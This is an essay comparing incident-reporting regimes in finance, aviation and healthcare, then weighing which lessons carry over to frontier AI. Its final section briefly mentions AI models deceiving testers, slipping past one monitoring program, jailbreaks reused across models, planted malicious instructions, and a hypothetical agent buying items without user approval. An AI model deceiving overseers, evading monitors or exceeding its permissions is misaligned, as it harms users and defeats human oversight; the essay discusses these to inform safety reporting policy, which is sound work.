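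In an emergency, an official needs a few facts within hours, even if some turn out to be wrong. Someone drafting a rule can wait a year but needs complete and consistent data, and a prosecutor needs evidence that will stand up in court. One report can rarely meet all of these needs, which is why some countries, such as Slovenia, set staged reporting deadlines.

### Arrival, understanding and action

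Information protects people only if it passes three tests:

- Arrival: it reaches the authority in time for the decision.
- Understanding: somebody at the authority recognises what it means.
- Action: the authority has the power to reduce the danger and is willing to use it.

Suppose an industry has 100 serious hazards. Reports reveal 60 of them in time, officials recognise half of those, and the authority acts on a third of the hazards they recognise, so it deals with ten. If firms reported all 100 in time and the other proportions stayed the same, it would deal with about 17. Although a legislature can compel firms to report, it can't make officials notice what matters, and extra reports can make important hazards harder to notice, as with the banks that reported every transfer.

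Reports of some events reach authorities more easily than reports of others. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, whereas American hospitals recorded 14% of patient harm in the first of the two national samples. Bird strikes are easy to distinguish from normal flight, and the FAA receives reports from more than ten systems. Its air traffic staff supplied 7% of the wildlife reports and added details to another 7% that others had submitted.

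An authority can fully understand a danger and still lack the power to act on it. Some bodies can only investigate and advise, including almost all of the AI evaluation bodies examined in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

### Hedge funds after the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American authorities knew little about hedge funds, private investment funds that often borrow heavily. Many of their managers did not have to register with the SEC. When a large fund collapses, the banks that dealt with it may lose money. The fund may also have to sell its investments quickly, which lowers their value for other holders.

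The Dodd-Frank Act gave the SEC authority to collect reports from managers of private funds. The managers file Form PF, which covers a fund's size, borrowing, investments and lenders. The SEC shares the data with other financial authorities but keeps individual answers confidential, because rivals could profit from knowing what a fund holds.

Under the original rules, managers of large hedge funds filed every quarter and had 60 days after the quarter ended. A fund that lost a fifth of its value on 2 January could wait until 30 May to file that quarter's figures. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, later used the filings to work out how hedge funds had sold government bonds during the market panic of March 2020, but the filings arrived too late to help anyone during the panic. In 2023 the SEC added a requirement that managers of large hedge funds report certain events,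 such as a loss of at least 20% over ten business days, within 72 hours.

A shorter reporting deadline does not help if the rules exempt the firm. Archegos, which invested one family's fortune, did not have to file Form PF because the law exempted such family offices. In March 2021 it could not pay its banks, and Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. Each bank knew the size of its own trades with Archegos, but not how much the firm had borrowed from the others. An authority with all the banks' figures could have worked out the total, but none received them all.

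### Major technology incidents at European financial firms

The European Union requires a much wider range of financial firms to report when their technology fails. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms, trading venues and crypto companies, among others. They must report "major" incidents, meaning those that badly affect systems supporting critical or important functions, whether the cause is a cyberattack or a faulty software update. The thresholds cover the length of the outage, the number of clients and transactions affected, the countries involved, lost data and cost.

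| Report | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | The little that the firm knows so far |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | More detail, including effects on clients and transactions |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Root cause, remedies and costs |

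Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. on Monday that its payment app has failed, and decides at 1 p.m. that the incident is major. The initial notification is due by 5 p.m. If the bank files it then, the intermediate report is due by 5 p.m. on Thursday, and the final report is due a month after the bank files the intermediate one. Even if the bank spent all day deciding, it would have to notify its authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

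The national authority passes the details to the European Central Bank and to the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and financial markets. They can then alert other countries.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the first annual results, which no bank could have worked out from its own records. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, an average of 0.18 per firm. Banks accounted for more than 60% of them, with an average of 0.57 per bank. About a third of all incidents affected more than one country, and 8% affected more than ten. In 29% of cases the failure began outside the reporting firm, for instance at a software supplier or another financial company.

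Two events in 2025 show how far a single failure can spread. On 27 February, a faulty storage component stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours and delayed some salaries and pensions. On 28 April, Spain and Portugal lost electricity for about ten hours. Backup generators kept the major banks' data centres running, but many customers had no internet connection and card terminals ran out of battery. A reporting regime that covered only failures of the banks' own computers would have missed much of that disruption.

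Authorities received most of the information, although around 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025 still had no final report by 5 February 2026 and are left out of the totals. The information was harder to interpret than to obtain. Every bank affected by a supplier's failure has to report it, so one failure can add dozens of incidents to the count. One firm applied the criteria differently for a long period, which inflated the figure for its whole sector. Some firms entered a date in the field for money recovered, and firms reported no costs for almost 40% of incidents, even though costs are supposed to include the time staff spend dealing with an incident.

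The European Supervisory Authorities warn that the number of incidents is not a measure of risk, but they suggest that the low share of cyberattacks, 10% of the total, shows that firms' defences work. The share could also be low because firms missed some attacks or reported them under another category. The authorities suspect that banks under-report payment-related incidents by not selecting every category that applies.

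It is too early to tell whether this information will lead to much action. For 2026, the authorities plan to issue more guidance, run automatic data checks and help national authorities chase overdue reports. Matching the incidents with DORA's register of technology contracts is more promising, because it could reveal which suppliers cause incidents at many firms at once, including those that EU authorities have designated as critical and can oversee directly.

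### Close encounters near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route. A PSA Airlines jet was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National. They collided over the river, and all 67 people on board died.

The FAA had drawn the route so close to the approach path that a helicopter over the east bank at the published limit of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The gap was smaller farther out over the water, and the Black Hawk was flying above the limit.

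The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined what was already on record. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these counts for encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Period | Encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports through airline schemes | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS, a programme that pools safety data |
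| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA's ASRS | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Everyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Radar: within 500 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 348 | FAA |

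According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the FAA could have used the data at any time. The largest and best-known number, 15,214, counts encounters within a nautical mile (1.85 km), rather than near misses, and covers 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights in that period. Pilots are allowed to pass closer than that if one crew can see the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, and radar data do not show when this was happening. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

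One common measure of danger even made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens, and it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system does not give these instructions to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the measure left out the last part of the approach, where airliners crossed Route 4.

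The FAA had information that others could have used but did not have. The Army took no part in ASIAS, and PSA could not see the radar-based counts. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an airliner's collision warning, and one that found out changed its procedures. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA, each for a different group of aviation workers. Separate programmes bring in reports that a single programme would miss, but someone has to combine the reports.

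The FAA had data on the danger but did not understand it. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its software flagged 874 risky encounters in radar data from the area around the airport, and the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, the reviews mostly assessed compliance with the rules rather than risk. A dangerous practice could therefore look acceptable as long as it was legal, however often it happened. The FAA also had no objective definition of "too close" that it could use to compare airports or track one over time.

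Warnings are easier to find once people know where the crash happened. The pilots' 85 reports were among 16,116 about the airport, and the controllers' 90 were among 172,518. An analyst trying to predict the next accident would have had many other possible warnings to consider.

But controllers at the airport had already identified this one. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group made more proposals in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why the FAA did not adopt them. It also wanted the helicopter chart to show "hotspots" where collisions were more likely. The FAA refused, saying in part that the term referred to movements on the ground.

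The FAA could have acted before the accident but did not. In March 2025, three days after the NTSB urged it to close part of Route 4 while certain runways were in use, the FAA removed that part from its charts altogether. Before the accident, its own rules required it to review the route every year, but investigators found no evidence that it had done so. Jana Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on the safety data, also reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that people in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

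The NTSB can recommend changes but not order them. In 2008 it criticised the FAA for planning not to require equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. In November 2024 the FAA was still declining to extend its requirements. In an NTSB simulation of the accident, a system using such equipment warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the actual warning.

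After the investigation, the NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of close encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in one. These changes would help information reach the FAA and help the FAA understand it. They would also make it harder for the FAA to reject a proposal like the one to move Route 4 without explaining why, but the FAA would still make the decision.

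### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors depend less on incident reports than most authorities do, because they can read a bank's internal documents and question its managers. This access did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California. The bank's customers were largely technology companies and their investors, and it had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. The authorities closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

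Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review in April 2023 of how the Fed had supervised Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had found weaknesses in how it managed its cash, interest-rate risk and internal controls.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable it had become as it grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Their larger failure was that they acted too slowly on the problems they did see. Examiners noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. That year they also began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to improvements, but they had not finished it when the bank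 collapsed.

Barr partly blamed a 2018 law and the lighter rules that the Federal Reserve adopted afterwards. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting. Under that pressure, supervisors can keep putting off action to wait for another examination. Barr's explanation deserves some caution, because he favoured stricter rules and the lighter ones dated from before he took office. It is also impossible to know whether faster supervisors would have saved the bank, since its bonds had already lost much of their value by late 2022 and a supervisory finding could not reverse that loss.

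### Injury reports that doctors could not see

American medical device manufacturers normally send the FDA a separate report for each serious injury or malfunction, and the agency puts a version in a public database. From the late 1990s until 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers instead send periodic spreadsheets summarizing many events, if the problems were ones it considered well known. These summaries did not appear in the public database.

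The FDA had a sensible reason for the arrangement. If its staff already know that a device sometimes fails in a certain way, reading another thousand full reports of the same failure takes time they could spend on something new. But a surgeon who checked the public database could not tell that most of the reports were elsewhere. Kaiser Health News, which exposed the practice in March 2019, found that the database contained fewer than 100 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016. The FDA had received nearly 10,000 further malfunction reports as summaries.

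The FDA had received the information, but in spreadsheet rows with little room for details such as what the surgeon was doing when the stapler jammed, which may have made the failures harder to understand. The main failure was again that the agency did not act on what it had. Telling surgeons was probably the simplest protection available, since a surgeon who knows that a stapler often misfires can choose another or have a backup ready, but the FDA's own rules kept the figures from them.

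The agency warned doctors about staplers in March 2019. That summer it ended the programme and published the old summaries, which covered more than five million events. In 2021 it placed staplers for internal use under stricter controls. Manufacturers can still summarise many malfunctions, but they must report deaths and serious injuries individually, and the summaries now go into the public database.

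## Where the three goals conflict and how regimes separate them

The stapler summaries saved the FDA's staff time, but they kept surgeons from learning how often staplers failed. An arrangement that suits one goal of reporting can damage another. The conflict rests on four premises:

1. People report their own mistakes candidly only if nobody will use the report to punish them.
2. An authority can punish only somebody it can name.
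3. Customers, workers and investors can put pressure on a firm only if they can see its record.
4. Regulators need technical and commercial detail that firms want to keep secret.

If all four are true, no single channel can serve every goal fully. A channel that hides names can't be used to punish people, and people report less detail when everything is published. Wei and Heim report that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

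The paper takes this claim from earlier research, and its classification could not have tested it. It sorts 28 reporting systems into 15 for learning and 13 for accountability and treats the two goals as mutually exclusive, so it has no category for a system that serves both. Two of the systems it counts as learning systems, both run by the FAA for people who work in aviation, can also lead to regulatory action.

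### Do the premises hold?

Fear of being identified is a main reason individuals don't report incidents, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the reports were protected from discovery in lawsuits, though the survey recorded their intentions, not their behavior. Some people remain afraid even when reports are anonymous. The need for protection also depends on the event. Pilots aren't blamed for hitting birds, and the FAA receives reports of most bird strikes, but a nurse who mixed up two vials could lose a lot by reporting it.

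A legal duty can produce reports even when those who report have little protection. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, compare two systems that covered New York's hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national scheme received 176 from the state over a similar period. The gap overstates the effect of the legal duty, because the voluntary scheme covered only the most serious events. The Joint Commission, which ran the voluntary scheme, also accredits hospitals, so a hospital that reported was volunteering bad news to a body with power over it.

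An authority has to know whom it is punishing, but that can be the hospital rather than an individual. It can penalise a hospital for keeping concentrated potassium on the ward without knowing which nurse picked it up. It can also rely on evidence other than the report, as the FAA does when a controller notices a pilot's violation.

Public pressure requires some information to be published, but not the reports themselves. The mining companies had to publish what government inspectors had found. An authority can likewise publish its own findings while keeping what staff told it confidential.

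Requiring commercial detail in reports conflicts more with publishing them than with giving them to a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms can give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government keeps it secure. But a firm may worry more about lawsuits than about competitors. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court, which would keep the detail from the regulator too.

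The conflict is therefore real but narrower than the argument implies. It is strongest when people report their own errors to an authority that could punish them and would not otherwise have found out.

### A duty for serious harm and an invitation for the rest

Many regimes require firms to report serious harm, which is hard to hide. They invite confidential reports about everything else, because the threat of a penalty does little to make people report near misses that leave no trace.

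Dixon and Frase call this a hybrid framework and want one for AI, with a further channel for the public. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend combining mandatory reports from AI developers with voluntary ones from users. They suggest the government could keep the reports confidential and still share anonymised findings with other developers.

The public channel fills gaps in the other channels but can't replace them. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency.

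Regulators can also learn from mandatory reports. In 2001, New York used its reports of operations on the wrong patient or body part to write new procedures. Dixon and Frase credit the procedures with helping to reduce such events from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance.

Extra channels make reporting more complicated. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlap. A firm under attack then has to work out whom to tell, and nobody has all the information. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem by having people report an oil spill or a railway accident to one office, which passes the report to the agency responsible. The agencies can still use the reports in different ways.

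### Three agencies in American aviation

American aviation divides the work by institution. Pilots confess mistakes to NASA, the NTSB investigates accidents, and the FAA enforces the rules.

One reason for having a separate investigator is the same as for NASA's role, which is that people talk more freely to somebody who cannot fine them. An investigator must also be free to blame the regulator. If the FAA had led the investigation into the collision near Reagan National, for example, it would have been judging its own decisions about the helicopter route.

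The NTSB lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim cite research finding that this participation, together with the board's lack of regulatory power and its insulation from politics, has made investigations more collaborative, and that firms join partly to get information. An aircraft manufacturer knows its product better than anyone else but has a stake in the findings, so the board reaches the conclusions itself. American law bars the board's reports on the cause of an accident from lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use the underlying facts.

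Investigators also depend less on candour than reporting schemes do. Dixon and Frase point out that the NTSB uses sensors and event recorders in aircraft, cars and ships, which show what happened even if the crew is dead or unwilling to talk. They recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. But thorough investigations are expensive, so investigators can study serious accidents in depth but not thousands of near misses.

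### Just culture in European aviation

The EU relies more on rules about how authorities may use reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers, controllers and ground staff to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They have 72 hours to report, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority (European Union, 2018, consolidated text). Anyone may report lesser events and hazards voluntarily, and mandatory and voluntary reports can go into the same database.

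Mandatory reports in Europe can go to the civil aviation authority, which would be like reporting to the FAA in the American scheme. To make this acceptable, the regulation requires those who handle reports to prevent their use for anything except safety, and to protect the identity of the reporter and of anyone the report mentions. The European reports are therefore meant for learning, while mandatory systems elsewhere usually serve accountability.

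The principle behind these rules is just culture. An organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes that are in keeping with their experience and training, but it does not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, and authorities may not use it against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, in the version that applies in the United Kingdom, withdraws this protection in two situations:

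- The person committed wilful misconduct.
- The person showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care that the circumstances evidently required. This must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety.

The European Commission (2021) concluded that the regulation had increased reporting, improved the data and contributed to safety. The finding on safety is harder to accept than the other two, because an increase in reports does not show that flying became safer. The Commission also found that most member states still lacked advanced arrangements between aviation authorities and the courts or prosecutors. This gap is serious because the regulation leaves national criminal law in place, and a pilot may fear a prosecutor more than an employer.

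The Commission's review, as published by EU Monitor, found that removing people's names does not always hide their identities, especially in smaller organisations. Small American railways have the same problem. A promise not to punish staff also does little for pilots who fear that their airline won't renew their contracts. Aviation Today's *EASA Report Exposes Safety Reporting Divide And Rising Aircrew Fatigue Concerns* describes a warning from the EU's aviation safety agency that insecure contracts and commercial pressure may deter crews from reporting fatigue.

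### A pilot who makes the same mistake three times

A first officer enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot, and the aircraft descends 300 feet too low before a controller notices. He reports it, and the airline gives him extra training. Four months later he makes the same mistake, and soon afterwards he makes it again. Does just culture still protect him?

Nothing suggests wilful misconduct, because the pilot did not want to fly at the wrong altitude. The risk was certainly obvious to him by the third flight, but repetition alone does not show whether he disregarded it or only knew about it.

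The answer depends on how he worked. If the airline requires both pilots to read the altitude aloud and he did so each time, he took the care expected of him. The fault may then lie in the display, his fatigue or his captain's failure to catch the error. The airline should also find out whether other pilots with similar training make the same mistake, because if many do, replacing him will not solve the problem.

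If he skipped the check on all three flights because he found it tedious, even after the airline had warned him, he is much closer to losing protection. The airline would still have to show that his conduct was a profound professional failure and that it caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Whether a descent seriously compromised safety might depend on whether it was towards another aircraft.

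Even if the pilot keeps his protection, the airline doesn't have to let him continue flying. A pilot who cannot reliably enter an altitude needs more training before he carries passengers again. That is a safety measure, but he may see it as punishment, and so may colleagues who are deciding whether to report their own errors.

The FAA's waiver uses a simpler rule. Its five-year limit applies even if the second error was honest. This rule is easy to apply and limits abuse, but it gives a pilot less reason to report a second mistake.

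The European test is fairer to someone who is careful but unlucky, though it requires a judgement about that person's state of mind. The employer often makes that judgement first, and may prefer to blame a pilot rather than its own training. The regulation therefore requires organisations to consult staff representatives before adopting internal just-culture rules. The *European Just Culture Declaration* on the website of ATCEUC, which represents air traffic controllers' unions, adds that organisations should regularly compare those rules with how staff perceive them.

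### Protected analysis in American hospitals

The 2005 US law that created Patient Safety Organizations separates learning from accountability by protecting certain documents. A hospital can collect incident reports and analyses in a separate system to send them to one of these organizations. The law makes this material confidential and keeps it out of most lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings.

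After a potassium death, for example, the family and the courts can still obtain the patient's medical record. The hospital must also file any report the state requires, and that report is not protected. The protection covers the hospital's separate discussion of why the vials were stored together and what to change. Hospitals have a reason to put as much as possible into the protected file, and they have fought patients in court over what it can include.

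Even so, protection has not been enough to produce national learning, as the health department's auditors found.

### Secret and public reports in finance

A listed American bank may have to report the same cyberattack twice. It must confidentially notify its federal regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours. If the attack is material to investors, securities rules also require the bank to announce it publicly, normally within four business days of deciding that it is material. The regulator can therefore start helping before the attackers or the bank's customers know that the attack has been detected, while investors still learn of a material attack from the public announcement.

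Bank examiners' findings are secret as well, and the bank itself is not allowed to publish them. If customers learned that examiners had given their bank a poor rating, they might all withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have recovered. Secrecy also makes it easier for managers to discuss weaknesses frankly.

Confidentiality kept Silicon Valley Bank's customers from seeing the 31 unresolved findings until the Federal Reserve published them after the collapse. However, the bank's public accounts had already disclosed large losses on its bonds, and most customers kept their money there until March 2023. Publishing the findings earlier might have forced the managers to act, or it might only have started the run sooner.

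### Which design suits which goal

| Design choice | Risk awareness | Incentive effect | Regulatory visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Staff, users and others who saw what happened | The firm, with independent checks | The firm, plus staff and users who know what it missed |
| Threshold | Low, to include near misses and hazards | High, for serious harm that is hard to hide or dispute | Whatever the authority could act on and has the staff to read |
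| Secrecy | Hide the names of individuals | Name the firm, but not necessarily the individual | Let the authority know the firm and the details |
| Publication | Lessons and de-identified accounts | The firm's verified record | Not essential, though statistics help outsiders check the authority |
| Penalties | None for honest mistakes | For poor safety and for concealment | For failing to report, but not for honest errors in an early notice |

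The awareness and incentives columns differ most. Regulatory visibility can be combined with either, but if the same authority receives confidential reports and imposes penalties, reporters must be able to trust its promise to keep those functions separate.

### Does confidentiality hide wrongdoing from victims?

A family that has lost someone may reasonably worry that a confidential inquiry is a cover-up. Wei and Heim cite cases in which manufacturers used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. A reporting regime could give firms another way to hide evidence.

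Defenders reply that a good regime protects the report but not the underlying facts. The family can still obtain medical records, question witnesses and sue, and just-culture rules don't protect deliberate wrongdoing. A separate duty to inform victims can also help. English hospitals, for example, must tell patients about serious safety incidents in their care. Defenders add that without confidentiality, the account might never have existed for the family to obtain.

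This reply works better for an error only the nurse knew about than for one the hospital would have investigated anyway. The family also loses information. Records may show that a nurse gave potassium, while the protected analysis explains that managers had ignored two earlier warnings. A regime can reduce that loss by requiring hospitals to tell families the causes and the planned changes, while withholding names and the staff's own statements.

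### Does cooperation breed capture?

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An authority that depends on voluntary reports may avoid tough enforcement for fear that the reports will stop. Wei and Heim observe that the FAA's voluntary programmes have made its relationship with the industry highly collaborative, and that a similar relationship in AI might raise concerns about capture.

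Hostility does not guarantee better information, however. Wei and Heim recount that when the American road safety regulator's requirements for documents about defects were vague, car manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers to its questions. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

Giving the reports to a body that does not regulate the industry avoids part of the problem, because that body has no enforcement role to compromise. It may also be more willing to look for bad news. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that regulators sometimes avoid inviting reports that could damage their own reputations. But the body may still depend on the regulator for funding, as NASA's scheme has depended on the FAA, and it needs the regulator to act on what it finds.

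## Which parts of the comparison hold for frontier AI

The case for incident reporting in frontier AI is an argument from analogy. Reporting has done some good in aviation, healthcare and finance, and frontier AI resembles those industries, so reporting should do some good in AI too. The argument is only as strong as the resemblance in the features that made reporting work. Six seem to matter most: many comparable events, agreed measures of harm, trained reporters with some protection, a competent authority, firms that will share with their rivals, and information that is safe to share. Aviation had some of these from the start. When NASA began receiving reports in 1976, it already employed people who understood cockpits, and the pilots who wrote to it flew similar aircraft under the same rules.

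### Plenty of failures, but few alike

AI fails often enough to supply plenty of reports. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, counts more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets have recorded since 2014. But these incidents have little in common. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases span many industries. Its examples include patrol robots that warded off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. No single remedy would fix both problems, and one expert probably couldn't investigate them both.

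Reports about one frontier model are more alike because many firms build products on it, but the model can behave differently in different products. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a model with modest abilities of its own can become a powerful agent when it is given tools and a lasting memory and allowed to work in a loop. A report that names the model but leaves out the tools therefore only partly identifies the system involved.

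It is also unclear how to count AI incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Suppose an update makes an AI agent delete the wrong file in one task out of 10,000, and customers run five million tasks before the developer corrects it. The resulting 500 deletions could count as one incident or as 500. Someone looking for the cause can treat them as one, since they all come from the same flaw, but someone measuring harm needs both the number of deletions and the total number of tasks, and the developer may be the only one who knows that total.

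### No common scale for harm

Deaths and stolen money are as easy to measure when AI causes them as when anything else does, but other harms have no agreed unit of measurement. Wei and Heim mention psychological manipulation and violations of civil liberties, which traditional safety science did not anticipate.

People also classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They think having several schemes is less harmful than having conflicting legal definitions. An analyst can use two schemes together, since one may sort incidents by cause and the other by harm, but a developer has to know which legal definition it must follow.

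Near misses are even harder to assess. Two aircraft 500 feet apart are closer to a collision than two a mile apart, even if the FAA never settled what distance was too close. Similarly, a model that gets past one monitoring program before a second one stops it has come closer to doing harm than a model stopped by the first. But how much closer depends on how often the second program fails, and often nobody knows that.

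### Who would write the reports?

A pilot usually notices the error, knows the procedures well enough to describe it, and holds a licence that the FAA can promise not to act against. Many of the people who see an AI system fail are ordinary users, who can say what happened to them but may not know which model the product runs on or whether the model was at fault. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report incidents.

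Pesticides are a closer comparison than aviation here, because the harm is spread among many people who each know part of what happened. Wei and Heim describe an American and international network for collecting and sharing reports of pesticide harm, which includes poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and farm workers. They expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly scattered among developers, the firms that build on their models, and users.

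A developer's own engineers know the most, but they hold no licence that an authority could suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would not help them. They are more like railway workers, who mainly fear their employer. Bommasani and colleagues found that many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law. An engineer who reveals that her company released a model without following its own safety policy may not have reported anything illegal, so she may have no protection.

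An engineer who reports a model's misbehavior often has less to fear than a pilot who reports an incident, because the engineer is not admitting a mistake of her own. The company then has more reason to fear blame, and it also decides whether to file the report.

### An authority that can use the reports

Kolt and colleagues think a government body should receive sensitive reports from developers only if it can keep the information secure, understand it, respond with adequate staff and legal powers, and act impartially.

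*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) shows how far US public funding for AI safety lagged behind private investment in AI. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million for 2024. Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in the developer Anthropic, 400 times as much. An annual budget and a private investment aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters. In California, developers file reports through a portal described in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A cybersecurity office may be better prepared for a report of stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, than for one about a model that deceived its developer.

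Opinions differ on how much it would cost to handle reports competently. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that governments can start small and do not necessarily need new agencies or huge budgets. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a federal agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they expect the benefits to be larger. The handful of frontier AI developers would send far fewer reports, but each might take months to investigate. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that the detail in aviation's public databases comes from investigations by specialist teams, and AI has no equivalent teams.

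This condition does not yet hold, but governments can correct that with money and time, which they cannot do for a shortage of comparable events. Expertise would still not guarantee action, since the FAA knew a great deal about aircraft and did not move Route 4.

### Sharing with rivals

Airlines have a common interest in safety, because a passenger frightened by one airline's crash may stop flying altogether. AI developers share some of this interest, because a disaster at one company could bring public hostility and stricter rules for all of them.

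But safety knowledge is harder to separate from the product in AI. An airline can warn others about a misleading chart without giving away anything it could sell. Kolt and colleagues point out that a state-of-the-art method of alignment, which makes a model act as its developer intends, is both a safeguard and a capability. A developer that explains its method may therefore help its rivals improve their products.

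Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reporting works best for risks that everyone concerned wants to reduce. Developers would probably be quicker to share a warning about criminals who steal model weights than to admit that their own model had deceived its testers. Wei and Heim offer the American Dam Directory as an encouraging example of cooperation. It combines records from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. However, AI developers may be less willing to share information because, unlike dams, they compete for customers.

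### Reports that double as instructions

A report of how a user got a model to explain the production of a dangerous virus might help another person do the same, whereas a pilot's account of a misheard clearance is of little use to someone who wants to crash an aircraft. Kolt and colleagues call this risk an information hazard. Criminals could intercept a report, or someone entitled to read it could misuse it.

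A report about one AI product can reveal a danger to others. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that people can reuse a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards, against many other models. Other developers therefore need the exact wording to protect their own products, but publishing it would be reckless for the same reason. In computer security, people who find a flaw commonly tell those who can fix it before they tell everyone else. AI developers could do the same, but a public newsletter like *CALLBACK* could carry only a general version of the most dangerous cases, without some of the technical detail that makes the lessons useful.

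### Where AI has the advantage

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can log what the user asked, what the model produced and which tools it used. These logs do not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to admit a mistake. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for investigating AI agents using such logs. The method traces a failure to the model's training, to its surroundings (such as malicious instructions planted in something it read), or to an error such as misinterpreting a request.

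But somebody still has to notice that there is something to investigate. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't show how many both people and monitors missed. Logs can also contain private conversations, and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details after a company has disguised them.

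The other advantage is that one correction can reach every copy of a model. After the potassium death, each hospital had to move its own vials. A developer that hosts its model can change it once for all its customers, without relying on thousands of people to read a bulletin. However, a new flaw can spread just as fast. The advantage disappears if the developer has published the weights, because copies then run on other people's computers, where the developer can't correct them. Ansari adds that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model.

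### Hiding one developer among five

Suppose five frontier developers agree to share de-identified reports, and one of them sends this account: "In the first week after release, an agent that can make purchases bought items without the user's approval. The safety team found the problem while testing for deception." Only two of the five released a model that month, and only one of those two sells an agent that can make purchases. Anyone who follows the industry can tell which developer sent the report, even though it doesn't name one.

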